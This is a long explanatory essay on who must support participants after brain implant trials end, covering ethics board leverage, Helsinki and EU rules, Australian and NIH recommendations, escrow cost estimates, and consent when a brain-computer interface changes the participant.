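An ethics board has the most power before a trial starts, because the researchers need its approval and have not yet operated on anyone. It can refuse to approve a study that lacks a funded plan for removing the implant. American boards must judge whether a study's risks are reasonable in relation to its benefits, but the rules give them no guidance on whether to count the risk that participants will lose support after the study. Saver and Saver add that boards are more used to assessing physical risks than the danger of participants being abandoned.

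After surgeons have implanted the first devices, a board can still monitor the study, ask for changes and withdraw its approval. But threatening to withdraw approval is awkward, because losing approval could end the study for people who already depend on it and cause the loss of support that the board was trying to prevent.

After the last study visit, an ethics board can no longer stop a study by withdrawing approval. It can only threaten to reject future studies, which a university team planning another study might take seriously but an investigator about to retire would not. Funders have a similar problem because the US National Institutes of Health has limited authority over researchers who have already spent their grant.

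The model contract is one of two arrangements in the Dutch protocols that partly get round this. A board can insist on the contract's terms while it can still refuse approval, and they continue to bind the manufacturer after it no longer can. The hospital could enforce the contract, but the Amgen cases suggest that a participant who had not signed it might not be able to, at least in America.

The other option is to keep the research going. In the BCI trials, participants could continue using an unapproved device as long as they did so within a study, and one such agreement could be extended every year in consultation with the participant and the insurer. Presumably a board would keep some oversight while the study continued. But the participant has to remain a research subject to keep the implant working. She can still withdraw at any time, though she may lose her device if she does, and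 a yearly extension gives her only a year's security at a time.

Where no such arrangement exists, continued care may depend on the conscience of whoever ran the trial. A bioengineer who had tested an implant in the peripheral nerves told Higgins and colleagues about using a little money from current grants to support people from past studies. The bioengineer expected to continue, but added that "eventually I may not have grants, or I might retire or die".

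## 2024 to 2026: new guidance, funded exit plans and the case against special rules

The bioengineer who supported former participants with leftover grant money did so because nobody had planned for that support. Between 2024 and 2026, several groups tried to set out what such a plan should include. The World Medical Association revised the Declaration of Helsinki, UNESCO (the United Nations agency for education, science and culture) produced a recommendation on neurotechnology, and expert groups in Europe and Australia published detailed advice for implant trials. These groups agree fairly well on what participants should get, but much less on who has to pay. Legal scholars also disagree about whether brain implants should have their own rules at all.

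### Which rules are binding

The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (1964), last amended in October 2024, is a statement of ethical principles. It has no legal force of its own but still matters in practice. A Dutch ethics board, for example, cited it against a plan to remove implants after a year. Paragraph 34 now requires sponsors and researchers to arrange, before a trial starts, for themselves, a health system or a government to provide post-trial support to every participant who still needs an intervention "identified as beneficial and reasonably safe in the trial".

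The version that Hansson quoted did not include the words about safety. Neither version settles whether a benefit to one person is enough, which was the problem in BROADEN. Saver and Saver add that the paragraph doesn't specify how long support should last, so someone with a chronic illness can't tell whether to expect it for life. It also makes nobody responsible, so a sponsor could name the health system as the provider and consider its obligation met.

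The European Union's Medical Device Regulation is binding law in every member state, and van Stuijvenberg and colleagues explain how three of its articles apply to implant trials. Article 62 gives participants the right to withdraw at any time, protects their physical and mental integrity, and forbids undue influence on their consent. Article 63 requires researchers to explain what happens if someone stops taking part. Article 69 requires member states to make sure that participants can get compensation for damage from taking part, through insurance, a guarantee or a similar arrangement.

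Article 69 would clearly help someone who had a brain bleed during surgery. It is less clear whether a battery that runs out after the manufacturer goes bankrupt counts as damage from the study. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues recommend that insurance policies explicitly cover bankruptcy, which would hardly be necessary if the article already guaranteed that cover.

UNESCO's 2025 recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology is addressed to governments and does not bind them. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues, who worked from the draft, cite it to support insurance against bankruptcy, hardware that works with later devices, and long-term safety monitoring, and to oppose the forced removal of implants.

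None of this gives American participants much to enforce. The Amgen rulings were about what one company had promised, but *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Post-Trial Access* (Foulkes, Versalovic and colleagues, 2026) describes two other decisions that rejected broader claims to unapproved treatments. In 1979 the Supreme Court refused terminally ill cancer patients access to Laetrile, an unapproved drug that doctors have since discredited. In 2007 a federal appeals court found no constitutional right to experimental drugs that had passed only the first phase of testing. The judges in *Abney v. Amgen* advised ethics boards to make clear beforehand that participants might be refused further treatment, which protects sponsors at least as much as participants.

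### Removal, refusal and money

In February 2026, van Stuijvenberg and colleagues published recommendations whose wording shows the basis for each one. "Must" marks a legal requirement, "should" comes from an ethical guideline, and "it is recommended" reflects support in the academic literature. This helps an ethics board see which recommendations it can insist on. The group did not use a formal consensus process or systematically seek input from a wider range of ethics boards or policymakers, so the document's authority rests mainly on its arguments and legal citations.

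The group wants consent to be a conversation that continues through the study. Researchers can schedule some of these discussions, such as those at enrolment and the end of screening. Other occasions for asking again can't be scheduled, such as when a participant's carer leaves or the participant's character or mental state changes. The doctors and nurses who treat the participant should stay out of the consent process, because people find it hard to refuse someone they depend on. The group also wants separate consent for removal, as in Ellen's case, and notes that some countries' laws may already require it. Repeating the information seems sensible, given how many participants forget it, though nobody has yet shown that this solves the problem.

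The ban on forced surgery has the strongest grade. Participants must have a choice about full or partial removal, both during the study and at its end. The group bases this on article 62, the European Convention on Human Rights and the Declaration of Helsinki, among other sources.

Like Hansson, the group holds that a study should not start unless it has the money to let participants leave and have the device removed. It adds that a lack of money must not force participants to have the implant removed if they want to keep it. This second condition is more expensive to meet because upkeep can go on for decades.

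The group would also offer continued use to everyone who benefits, and it counts benefits that a clinical test might miss, such as a regained sense of agency or the value someone places on seeing a little light. This is more generous than Helsinki's paragraph 34, and it would have covered the BROADEN participants who asked to keep their stimulators. But the offer, the most costly item in the document, is only "recommended", the weakest grade.

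The group uses "must" in its heading on bankruptcy but weaker wording in the text below, where it says that legal experts on the ethics board should examine the risk and researchers should explain it during recruitment. The group also suggests insurance schemes specifically for sponsor bankruptcy, but admits that someone still has to work out with insurers and developers whether these are practical.

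### Turning away people who would refuse removal

The same document that forbids forced removal allows a study to exclude people who say in advance that they would refuse to have the implant removed. An infected implant can become so dangerous that removal is the only good treatment, and a surgeon who implants one in someone determined never to give it up knowingly risks the patient refusing that treatment.

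But a participant who accepts removal at screening can refuse it three years later, and the team must respect the refusal, so the criterion can't guarantee that necessary removals will happen. It mainly excludes people who admit they would refuse, and someone who has run out of treatments has an obvious reason not to admit it. The criterion could also do harm later. If a participant had to accept removal to join the study, she and her surgeon may both feel that she has already agreed to it, which would defeat the purpose of asking her again.

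It matters what the person is refusing. Someone who would keep an infected implant at any cost is taking a serious medical risk, which the team would also have to deal with. Someone who objects to a removal scheduled for the end of the study may only want to keep a device that works. Turning her away might protect the sponsor's timetable more than her health, though there are exceptions, such as the five-day Dutch study of paraplegic volunteers. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues' phrase "refusal of explantation from the start" is broad enough to cover all of these people.

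The group also asks researchers to justify every exclusion criterion, and warns against ruling out whole categories of people because of a psychiatric diagnosis or a high rate of removals. A board that applied the same standard to this criterion would probably accept it only for medically necessary removal. It would also want the team to find out why a candidate objects, because a good conversation may ease a fear of surgery but won't change a settled conviction. The team would also have to tell everyone who passes that they can still change their minds. This is an inference from the group's other recommendations, which leave the details of the criterion open.

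### Australia and the NIH

Nathan Higgins, who led the 2024 survey of investigators, then organised a panel on what trials in Australia should do. Higgins, Blakely and colleagues (2026) report in *Recommendations on post-trial responsibility in implantable neural device research* that 24 experts took part in two workshops and 14 of them then voted anonymously on 11 recommendations. Eight passed with no votes against, and the other three each had at least 88% support. This agreement came from a small panel. Ten of its members came from bioethics or philosophy, and as far as the organisers knew, none had ever used a neural implant.

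The two recommendations on consent would require researchers to tell participants fully what will happen after the trial and to explain it in a way that suits each person's ability to communicate and understand. Two more would involve families, carers, doctors and people who have lived with the condition. Another three would have researchers and ethics boards plan what happens if a device's development stops, how people leave the study, and who will look after their implants. The rest deal with insurance, regulation, unequal access to trials and aftercare, and the lack of a proper ethical framework.

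Researchers should say whether the protocol includes removing the implant, what might lead them to recommend removal, and how long the trial will pay for it. The national ethics application form should include a question about what happens if a company discontinues the device. Ethics boards should check whether only one specialist can program the device, since that specialist may retire. Participants who live far from the hospital may need help with travel costs after the trial, when reimbursement usually stops.

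The panel also found an insurance problem that gets less attention in the European document. Australian sponsors must compensate people for injuries from a trial, but it is unclear what happens if an injury appears after the trial has closed and the agreements have expired. A participant with an unapproved device may then have no cover. The specialists who could help may also lack cover, and so may be reluctant to work on the implant.

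The Australians do not go as far as the European rule against starting a trial without enough money. They assumed that the country's institutions and funding would stay roughly as they are, and they did not want to put an "insurmountable burden" on sponsors. That concern had some basis, because when the Australian regulator planned to send more devices through its slower and costlier approval route, an industry consortium warned that companies might run fewer first-in-human trials there. For devices that the public health system won't pay for, the Australians suggest a central fund to help with maintenance and repairs.

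In the United States, a neuroethics working group advises the BRAIN Initiative, the brain-research programme of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The initiative's *Continuing trial responsibilities for implantable neural devices* sets out two principles the group settled on. The first is that researchers should plan for participants' likely needs and tell them about the plan. The second, more narrowly worded, is that the professionals involved have a "limited, shared responsibility to take reasonable steps" to help people keep devices that benefit them.

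The working group has also collected some practical ideas, which Saver and Saver list. Participants could join a follow-on study in return for help with the cost of the device. They could also go to the front of the queue if the FDA approves it. Medicare or another public programme could cover the device between the end of the trial and approval. These are not formal guidelines, but the NIH, unlike the other groups, has grant money to award. Foulkes and colleagues point out that some of its funding calls now require applicants to submit a long-term care plan for patients, so a research team without one can lose a grant.

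### Making an exit plan enforceable

In *Where Is the Exit?* (2024), Franziska Schönweitz and four colleagues called for every trial of an experimental neural device to have a well-structured exit plan that everyone involved would work out together before the trial began. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues cite the paper, along with other work, when they say such arrangements should include the possibility of continued use, options for removal, and medical and psychological care for participants whether or not they keep the implant.

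Saver and Saver agree that trials need plans, but they object that this paper and others like it offer little detail on enforcement, which is hardest once a company has failed or a study has ended.

They want regulations that direct ethics boards to make the sponsor or research team post a bond, buy insurance or put funds into a separate account before the study starts. A board could waive this only by giving written reasons. With a bond, a third party promises to pay if the sponsor doesn't. With an escrow, the sponsor hands over the money at the start and an independent holder releases it for agreed purposes. The advantage of both is that nobody has to win an argument or a lawsuit to get the money when it is needed.

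One such argument involved NeuroPace, a small American company that ran into financial trouble after spending years developing an epilepsy implant. It asked academic hospitals and insurers to help with the care of its trial participants, but they declined. In the end the company donated devices, and doctors agreed to treat uninsured participants for free. The hospitals promised only to look for free or cheaper care.

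A sponsor may also have a good reason to stop supporting a device, and Saver and Saver don't want to trap companies in a failed design. They suggest that the protocol and consent form specify in advance what level of risk or lack of effect would justify stopping, and that neutral experts check the decision. If a company sells the technology, a "legacy program" would oblige the buyer to keep supporting existing participants. Cirtec's purchase of Nuvectra's designs created no such obligation.

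If the only engineer who understood a decoder has taken another job, even a full escrow account may not be enough to restore it. Saver and Saver accept this, but reply that the money would at least pay for standard treatment. That would help someone with depression who can try another therapy, but it would do much less for a paralysed person who has lost their only means of starting a conversation.

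Interoperable parts would solve some problems that funding can't. If companies used the same batteries, a patient could get a replacement after the manufacturer closed. Common hardware might also let a participant move to a newer system without having everything taken out, which is why van Stuijvenberg and colleagues favour it too. But engineers are still trying out very different electrodes, and a standard set too early could hold back a better design. Standardising batteries and connectors first seems safer.

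Saver and Saver also propose a public registry of neural implants that would list every report of harm and every recall. It would help someone like Ellen find out whether her model of lead had a known fault. But as they describe it, the registry would track device safety and not who still had support, so it wouldn't show if a company had abandoned hundreds of people.

Their last proposal is that the FDA should require a short study in a few people before a larger trial, so that fewer people would have an implant if it failed. Mayberg's earlier study of 20 people had looked so promising that a small study probably would not have prevented the trouble with BROADEN, though some critics thought it might have. A small study is most useful for finding faults that show up quickly, such as a broken lead. It is much less useful for judging whether depression has lifted because of the current.

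### An escrow for ten participants

How much money would an escrow need? Suppose that ten people join a trial and that the sponsor must cover ten years of care after it ends. One way to calculate the deposit is:

E = (N × R) + k × (T × F + n × G) + S

E is the deposit and N is the number of participants. R is the cost of removing one implant, and k is the number of people who keep theirs. Each person who keeps an implant needs T years of check-ups at F dollars a year, and n new generators at G dollars each. S is the shared cost of supporting the technology, such as an engineer's time, and is zero if nobody keeps the device. The deposit covers removal even for people who keep their implants, because they may want to leave later.

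The figures below are assumptions. Removal costs $15,000, slightly more than the average Vooijs and colleagues reported for DBS systems, to allow for counselling. A generator costs $14,000, as in BROADEN, and each person who keeps a device needs two. Check-ups cost $2,000 a year, which is a guess. For a standard stimulator, S is zero, because the hospital already treats other patients with the same equipment. For a custom BCI, S is $100,000 a year for part of an engineer's time and some software, which is also a guess. The figures exclude inflation and interest.

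| Participants who keep the device | Standard stimulator | Custom BCI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| 2 of 10 | $246,000 | $1,246,000 |
| 5 of 10 | $390,000 | $1,390,000 |
| 8 of 10 | $534,000 | $1,534,000 |
| 10 of 10 | $630,000 | $1,630,000 |

Each person who keeps the stimulator adds $48,000 to the cost. In BROADEN, 44 of 90 people asked to keep theirs. At that rate, about five in ten would keep the device and the total would be $390,000. But the sponsor can't know the number in advance, so to honour everyone's choice it would have to deposit the full $630,000 and wait to get $240,000 back.

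For the BCI, most of the money goes to a shared cost that the sponsor must pay in full even if only one person keeps the device. Going from two users to ten raises the total by less than a third. This may be partly why small groups of users are so easy to abandon. It is also the best financial argument for common parts and software, which would spread the shared cost over many trials.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions. The deposit would pass $1 million if all ten people with a standard stimulator also needed a replacement system and each system cost $40,000, the estimate for replacing an obsolete spinal cord stimulator.

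Even the lower figure is a lot for a small company. BROADEN cost roughly $10 million for 90 implanted participants, or about $111,000 each, and an escrow of $63,000 per person would have raised that by more than half. Insurance might be cheaper, since an insurer pays only when a sponsor fails. If one sponsor in five failed, the insurer would pay an average of $126,000 on the $630,000, before its own costs and profit. But start-ups tend to fail together when investors lose interest in a field, so the claims might all arrive at once, and insurers might not want the business.

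### The case against special rules

These sums help explain why Saver and Saver are wary of the remedy even though they describe abandonment at length. They call the idea that brain technologies need stricter rules than the rest of medicine "neuroexceptionalism", and they think most of the arguments for it are too weak to establish it.

Many concerns about neural implants also apply to other medical treatments. People with neural implants often forget what researchers told them about aftercare, but studies have found poor recall among patients having hip replacements or taking antibiotics too. Some antidepressants and steroids for asthma can also change personality. Pacemakers and breast implants stay in the body for years. Someone may feel that an artificial limb is part of them, or depend on a heart implant to walk and eat unaided. People with advanced cancer also join trials out of desperation.

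Drugs, too, can have lasting effects, though Saver and Saver's evidence for this is uneven. They cite a study in which people who had taken benzodiazepines for more than three months were more likely to be diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease later, but a population study of that kind can't easily show that the drugs were the cause. The Amgen trial is a better example, because its participants came to depend on a drug and then lost it.

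If the problem is general, a rule for neural implants alone would be unfair to other patients, and it might backfire. If a brain implant came with decades of obligations and a heart implant didn't, some companies would choose to develop the heart implant, and people with untreatable depression or paralysis would be worse off. Saver and Saver have other worries about a broad duty of support. People who wanted to join a trial but lived too far away also have needs. Once a trial ends, no safety board is watching the data, and a company that keeps supporting a device may face lawsuits over how it performs.

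Saver and Saver's argument is serious, but it is a prediction. They give no example of a trial that a duty of support prevented, and they do not estimate how much support would deter a company. They are also less opposed to special treatment than they first appear. They would require funded plans for every technology whose users can be left without support, but they propose their parts standards, registry and short studies specifically for neural implants.

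### The case for distinct vulnerabilities

Foulkes and colleagues take the opposite view and call disputes over brain implants "sui generis", meaning in a class of their own. They give six reasons. Participants have severe illnesses that other treatments have failed to help. The device is implanted, so removing it and leaving it in both carry risks. Participants depend on specialists who may work at only a few centres. The device can become part of how participants see themselves and deal with other people. Participants may not have understood the risk of losing support when they consented. They often have nothing else to try, and little money or help.

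A former participant in a depression trial described depending on the implant: "If this turns off, I get sick again." For people who have a rebound, in which symptoms return worse than before the implant, a return to their original condition would have been better.

Foulkes and colleagues also think that failing participants will damage public trust, and with it the research. They fear that volunteers will stay away, while Saver and Saver fear that companies will, so both sides are worried about losing useful trials.

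Individually, most of the six reasons also apply to other patients. Cancer patients can be just as ill and short of options, and poor understanding of consent forms is widespread. Dependence on specialists is the strongest of the six reasons. Saver and Saver's own comparison with pacemakers supports it, because people with orphaned pacemakers can usually find help, while those with orphaned BCIs often can't.

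But that difference has more to do with how new the device is than with the brain. Early pacemaker patients were probably in much the same position, and someone with an experimental artificial heart would be now. The difference also doesn't apply to every neural implant, since many clinics support ordinary DBS systems for Parkinson's disease.

That points to a rule based on the device's characteristics. It could apply to any trial in which participants can't stop safely without help that only the sponsor or its partners can provide. It would cover most experimental BCIs, as well as Amgen's pumps and catheters if stopping the drug was dangerous, but many trials of standard stimulators would be excluded. Neither pair of articles proposes exactly this rule, which is an inference from the points on which they agree. It would address the complaint about unfairness but not the one about cost.

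Some evidence suggests that a general duty is workable. Roche, the Swiss drug company, has had a public policy on continued access since 2013, according to Foulkes and colleagues. It plans for access before a trial starts, chooses sites partly on whether they can go on providing basic services, and aims to leave participants "not worse off". However, Roche can spread the cost over a huge business, and pills don't need engineers to maintain them as brain implants do.

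### What would settle the argument

The dispute depends on facts that nobody has collected, including how often people lose support after trials of neural implants compared with trials of heart devices, artificial joints or long-term drugs. If the rates and the harm were similar, the case for treating the brain differently would be weak. A registry could provide the data if it recorded whether each participant still had a working device and someone to maintain it after five and ten years.

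Researchers could also test for rebound by comparing people who stop stimulation with people who stop a drug for the same illness, measuring both against their condition before treatment. If implant users regularly ended up worse than they began and drug users didn't, sponsors would owe them more than a return to ordinary care. It would be wrong to take a working treatment away from people just to find out, so researchers would have to learn what they could from people whose stimulation stopped because of flat batteries, infections or planned withdrawals.

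The effect on research is harder to measure, because a trial that never starts leaves no record. The NIH may be in the best position to study it, since some of its funding calls require a long-term care plan and others don't. It could compare how many applications each kind attracts, how much teams budget for aftercare, and whether participants get it. But a university team spending public money may behave differently from a start-up that has to set aside its investors' money for ten years.

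## Brain-computer interface trials since 2024: consent from a participant the device has changed

Several of the start-ups that would have to fund years of aftercare make brain-computer interfaces. Even if these companies put the money in escrow, their participants would still have to agree to the implant before knowing what living with it is like. By the time participants decide whether to leave, the implant may have changed what they can do, how they feel or how they see themselves, and it isn't obvious whether that decision or their original consent should count for more.

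### Where the trials stood in late 2026

Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016, makes a coin-sized implant that sits in a hole in the skull. A robot inserts its 64 thin threads, which carry 1,024 electrodes, into the part of the cortex that controls movement. Software turns the recorded signals into cursor movements or, in a newer trial, speech. The company had 12 participants in September 2025 and 21 in January 2026, according to a Reuters report that Human Progress quotes. In November 2026 it reported more than 30 and announced that the FDA had approved LINK, the first pivotal trial of an implantable brain-computer interface in the United States. A pivotal trial is the study a company mainly relies on when it applies to sell a device.

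The LINK trial is for people with ALS, a disease that progressively destroys the nerve cells that control movement. Silverman's *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* notes that the announcement gave neither the trial's size nor its length. AiSeek's *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026), an automated news summary, puts the follow-up at 24 months. Neuralink expected its first trial, PRIME, to take about six years. For VOICE, the speech trial, a registry entry on Syfrah lists outcomes up to 48 months after surgery. These early trials are small. Veeva lists 15 places in PRIME, and NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial* reports seven participants in Britain.

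Other devices are moving into daily use. In March 2026, after trials in 32 to 36 people, China approved NEO, a device that rests on the brain's outer membrane and helps people with paralysed hands. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) describes a man with ALS who has used a speech BCI independently every day for two years and works full time.

The companies' public material contains little about exit plans. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page describes what each trial investigates, quotes satisfied participants and invites people to join a registry in "just 7 minutes". It has nothing on removing the implant, replacing it or supporting it after the study. The consent forms presumably cover more, but people see them only when they are well into screening.

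University researchers have been more open about how a study ends. Jennifer Collinger of the University of Pittsburgh presented slides at the FDA on a BCI study that her university runs with the University of Chicago. *Informed Consent for Early Feasibility Device Studies* (Collinger, 2024) lists the stages from the first phone call to removal of the implant. Participants can expect about three days of testing a week for one to ten years, or roughly 1,500 days at the longest, and no direct benefit. The consent documents may run to 20 or 30 pages, so Collinger suggests discussing the key points one at a time, with family or carers present if possible.

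The evidence on long-term safety remains patchy. A review by Xing, Zhang and Tu (2026), published in October, found that the studies had few participants, some of whom appear in more than one. It treats the loss of a function that someone depends on as a safety problem, alongside infections and bleeding. Neuralink's first participant had this kind of loss within weeks. The review also proposes a common record for each participant, from before surgery to the end of use, though researchers have yet to test this in practice.

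### Noland Arbaugh's first two years

Noland Arbaugh has been paralysed below the shoulders since an accident in a lake in 2016. He told Kantrowitz (2024), in *Full Q&A*, that a drunk friend phoned to ask if he wanted a chip in his brain, and that he agreed on the spot. He then had screening calls with surgeons and psychiatrists, went through consent forms, and spent eight hours having tests at a hospital in Phoenix. He received the implant there in January 2024.

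Arbaugh had thought about the risk he was taking. He felt he would never forgive himself if he dropped out and the next person came to harm. Vance points out in *The Merge* that the company's first implant would, by definition, be the worst it ever made.

Soon after the operation, the threads began to pull out of his brain. His brain moved about three millimetres with each heartbeat, while the engineers had expected one. About a month after surgery he could no longer control the cursor, and he assumed that he was out of the study. He cried in the van on the way to visit the company. Popular Science's *85% of Neuralink implant wires are already detached, says patient* reports his account that Neuralink wanted to avoid further surgery. Its engineers instead rewrote the software to register the activity of groups of neurons rather than single neurons. He regained control of the cursor, and it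 became better than before, with perhaps 15% of the electrodes still in place.

Arbaugh regained control of the cursor, but that depended entirely on the engineers. If they had failed, his right to withdraw would have let him stop the research sessions and perhaps have the implant removed, but it would not have restored that control.

He kept the implant, and his life changed. The Dallas Express quotes a November 2025 post in which he recalled staying up all night and sleeping all day because nothing had been worth waking up for. With the implant, he started going to bed early. Neuralink's trials page quotes him as saying he found work through the implant. He told Fortune (2025) that he can't feel the device at all.

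He also has an older version of the device. He told Kantrowitz that he would love to try Neuralink's robotic arm, but that later participants with more working electrodes might control it better. By June 2026, according to Neuralink, surgeons had begun inserting threads through the dura, the tough membrane around the brain, without opening it. Someone in Arbaugh's position who is considering a replacement has to weigh a better device against another brain operation and the possible loss of a working implant. He could not have made that comparison in 2023, because he didn't know what having a cursor again would mean to him.

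### The Dutch patient who had to choose a state

Arbaugh says he has "never felt different" and is the same person as before. A stimulator can affect the person who must decide about it much more directly.

In 2004 the psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and his colleagues in Maastricht described a 62-year-old man with severe Parkinson's disease. Deep brain stimulation let him move well and look after himself, but it also made him manic. He behaved chaotically, ran up serious debts and did not think anything was wrong. Drugs failed to control the mania, and his doctors could find no stimulator setting that relieved the Parkinson's without causing it. With the stimulator off, he was clear-headed again but so disabled that he couldn't leave his bed.

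The patient could live in a nursing home with the stimulator off, lucid but immobile, or in a psychiatric hospital with it on, mobile but manic. His doctors judged that he was not competent to decide while it was on, so they turned it off before asking him. He chose stimulation, so they turned it back on, and he entered a psychiatric hospital under a legal commitment order.

This was ordinary treatment rather than an experiment, but it shows the problem most clearly because the doctors could choose whether the man made the decision with the stimulation on or off. They had good reasons for asking him when it was off. He could understand the options, and unlike nearly everyone who signs a consent form, he had already experienced both outcomes. But his memory of the mania may have been unreliable, and it is hard to turn down relief while lying helpless in bed.

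His decision also removed his ability to reconsider it until someone turned the stimulator off again, so periodic review was more important than the original choice. If the doctors had switched the device off at intervals and asked him again, he would have kept some control over his treatment. But his worst symptoms would have returned each time, so they couldn't have done this often.

Arbaugh's implant records brain activity but doesn't stimulate the brain, so nobody has a comparable reason to doubt his judgment. Future devices may both record and stimulate. Collinger's study already stimulates the cortex to produce a sense of touch, although that is very different from altering mood.

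### The argument from embodiment

In *Consent in flux*, the Chinese legal scholars Yue Zhao and Yuan Lin argue that a BCI can change what a participant would lose if it were removed, even when it leaves her judgment intact. They consider a participant who agreed at the start to have the device removed at the end. They think her agreement can be informed and voluntary when she gives it but no longer have authority after she has lived with the device.

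Zhao and Lin draw on the extended mind thesis of the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. In the best-known example, a man with memory loss writes everything in a notebook, carries it everywhere and trusts it without checking. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does the job of memory so well that it counts as part of his mind. Zhao and Lin apply similar tests to a BCI. They ask whether it is always connected, whether the person trusts and depends on it, and whether the person has stopped noticing it in use. If it passes, they argue, removing it takes away part of how the person acts, not just a tool.

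There is some evidence that people experience BCIs as part of themselves. In a German interview study of nine users, one woman said that on about the second day of training the robotic arm "became my arm". Another person got cross with themselves when the computer made a wrong move. A third found that emotions disrupted the signal so badly that "you completely have to be dead inside", which shows that a device can be closely tied to a person's mind and also unpleasant to use.

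There is much less evidence on losing such a device, and it rests heavily on the case of Rita Leggett, the NeuroVista participant. Zhao and Lin accept that nobody knows how common these experiences are. They limit their argument to long-term invasive devices that the person has come to depend on.

Arbaugh is an awkward case for the theory. He describes himself as very intimate with the technology, but he also says he is the same person and doesn't notice the implant. A supporter of the theory could say they would expect him not to notice it. But his reasons for keeping the implant don't depend on the theory. He uses it to work, talk to his friends and play video games, and he couldn't do these nearly as well without it. The argument seems to rest mostly on this functional dependence, which an ethics board can assess much more easily than whether a device has become part of someone's mind.

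China issued ethics guidelines on BCIs or neurotechnology in 2024, 2025 and January 2026. Zhao and Lin find that these cover disclosure and the right to withdraw, but not a participant who has changed her mind about removal. Hubei province has set a price of 3,139 yuan (about $440) for removing an invasive BCI, but has no equivalent arrangement for people who keep theirs. Zhao and Lin worry that this makes removal the default and quietly pressures participants to accept it.

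That worry is speculative, since they cite no participant who felt such pressure. A listed price for removal also helps anyone who wants to leave, and many American participants would welcome one. The real problem is that nothing comparable covers long-term support, which some users will want for decades now that NEO is an approved product.

Zhao and Lin propose a five-step procedure for deciding whether a participant keeps a device. Reviewers ask whether the person has become dependent on it, whether keeping it is safe, what the person wants now, and whether anyone can support it. If the device is safe and supportable and the person wants it, the fifth step is to let them keep it. This procedure suits Arbaugh's case, but where support is not feasible, it ends with "explantation should proceed", along with psychological care. Leggett's company had run out of money, so the procedure would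 have pointed towards removing the device, the same outcome Zhao and Lin cite as a warning.

Their suggested consent form has a similar weakness. It says the final decision will be "made in consultation with you", but doesn't guarantee that the participant can refuse. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues' ban on forced removal protects her better.

### Should the earlier decision bind?

The simplest way to resolve a conflict between the two decisions is to hold participants to the first. A participant who agreed to removal after two years joined the trial on those terms, and the sponsor planned and budgeted for them. Philosophers call this a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his sailors tie him to the mast and ignore his later orders. Such a contract makes sense when someone can predict that their judgment will fail.

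Participants can predict little about how the device will change them. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that ordinary planning doesn't work for some choices. In her most famous example, someone deciding whether to become a vampire can't know what it is like until they have done it, and doing it will change what they care about. Asking existing vampires doesn't settle the matter, because the change has already shaped their preferences. Paul concludes that people can't make such choices rationally by imagining how each outcome would feel, and can only decide whether they want to find out.

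The philosopher Elizabeth Harman has replied that we can learn a lot from other people's testimony, even about experiences we can't imagine. Her reply gets stronger as more people use a technology. Arbaugh had no earlier Neuralink user to ask, whereas someone joining LINK can listen to several. But company websites feature the users who are doing well, and very few people can describe what it is like to lose a BCI after years of use, so Paul's problem remains for the decision that matters most here.

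The first consent may still be valid even if the device has changed the participant. Zhao and Lin point out that childbirth, serious illness and a mastectomy can also transform people, and nobody thinks that this cancels every earlier agreement. Paul's argument is a reason to ask for consent again, and not to treat a participant's first answer about removing the device as final.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin and the law professor Rebecca Dresser disagreed about people who can no longer make competent decisions. Dworkin discussed Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed very happy with her days of reading, painting and peanut-butter sandwiches. He thought that if she had signed a document years earlier refusing life-saving treatment in the event of dementia, doctors should obey it. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying an afternoon, from critical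 interests, which concern what a person thinks makes their life as a whole a good one. In his view, the earlier Margo had the authority to decide how her life should go because she could still form a view about all of it.

Dresser disagreed, arguing that people who sign such documents usually know little about the condition they are writing about. Margo's present life has value to her, and doctors have a duty to the patient in front of them. If the illness has changed Margo enough, Dresser argued, it is also unclear why her former self's wishes should govern what happens to her now. Dworkin's account also seems to assume that people plan their lives around a grand design, which many don't.

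For implants, the dispute matters only once someone has lost the capacity to decide. Doctors don't use an advance directive against a competent adult who has changed her mind, so a sponsor could not use Arbaugh's 2023 consent to make him give up his implant in 2030. The Dutch patient's case is closer to Margo's. Dworkin's view supports following the decision the patient made while lucid, and Dresser's objection about ignorance is unusually weak because he knew what both lives involved. Her other point still applies, because if he had become frightened or miserable in the psychiatric hospital, a decision he made months earlier would have been a poor reason to leave the stimulator on.

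Advance decisions could soon matter in LINK, because up to half of people with ALS develop some change in thinking or behaviour, a minority develop dementia, and others may lose every reliable way of communicating. While she is still able to, a participant could record when she would want the implant switched off and whom she trusts to decide. In most legal systems she could use such a document to refuse treatment but not to demand it, so she could rule out an operation but couldn't oblige anyone to maintain her decoder.

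### Should the present decision bind?

If the participant is competent, the case for following her current wishes is strong. She has to live with the result, and she knows things about life with the device that she could not have known when she joined.

This answer is harder to apply to devices that affect motivation. The man in Robert Heath's laboratory protested when the researchers disconnected him, and the current may have caused his protest. When stimulation could be creating the wish to continue, doctors can turn it down, if that is safe, and see whether the wish survives. The person's response will not be neutral then either, since someone whose depression is returning may want the current back for good reasons. But doctors can find out whether the person understands the choice in both conditions and makes the same one.

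A recording BCI raises a more practical difficulty. Someone with ALS who can speak only through a decoder has to use it to answer questions about the decoder itself. At 99% accuracy, one word in a hundred is wrong, and the decoder could easily drop the word "not". It would be sensible for researchers to confirm any decision about removal by another route, such as eye movements, and to ask the question in more than one form. This is an inference from how the devices work, and none of the guidance discussed so far requires it.

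Present wishes also depend on which options the participant knows about. A participant who says she wants the implant out may really want to stop the testing sessions that come with it three days a week. If nobody has told her that she could leave the study and keep the device, she hasn't made the decision that the form records. Zhao and Lin therefore want researchers to explain, at the start and at each later conversation, that withdrawing from the study does not automatically mean having the device removed.

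### Asking again, with someone independent in the room

Zhao and Lin's main proposal is to repeat the consent conversation at set points: when the participant can reliably control the device, when she reports that it has changed her daily life, when the trial nears its planned end, and whenever she says she wants to keep the device or have it removed. For an approved device with no end date, they suggest repeating the conversation once a year.

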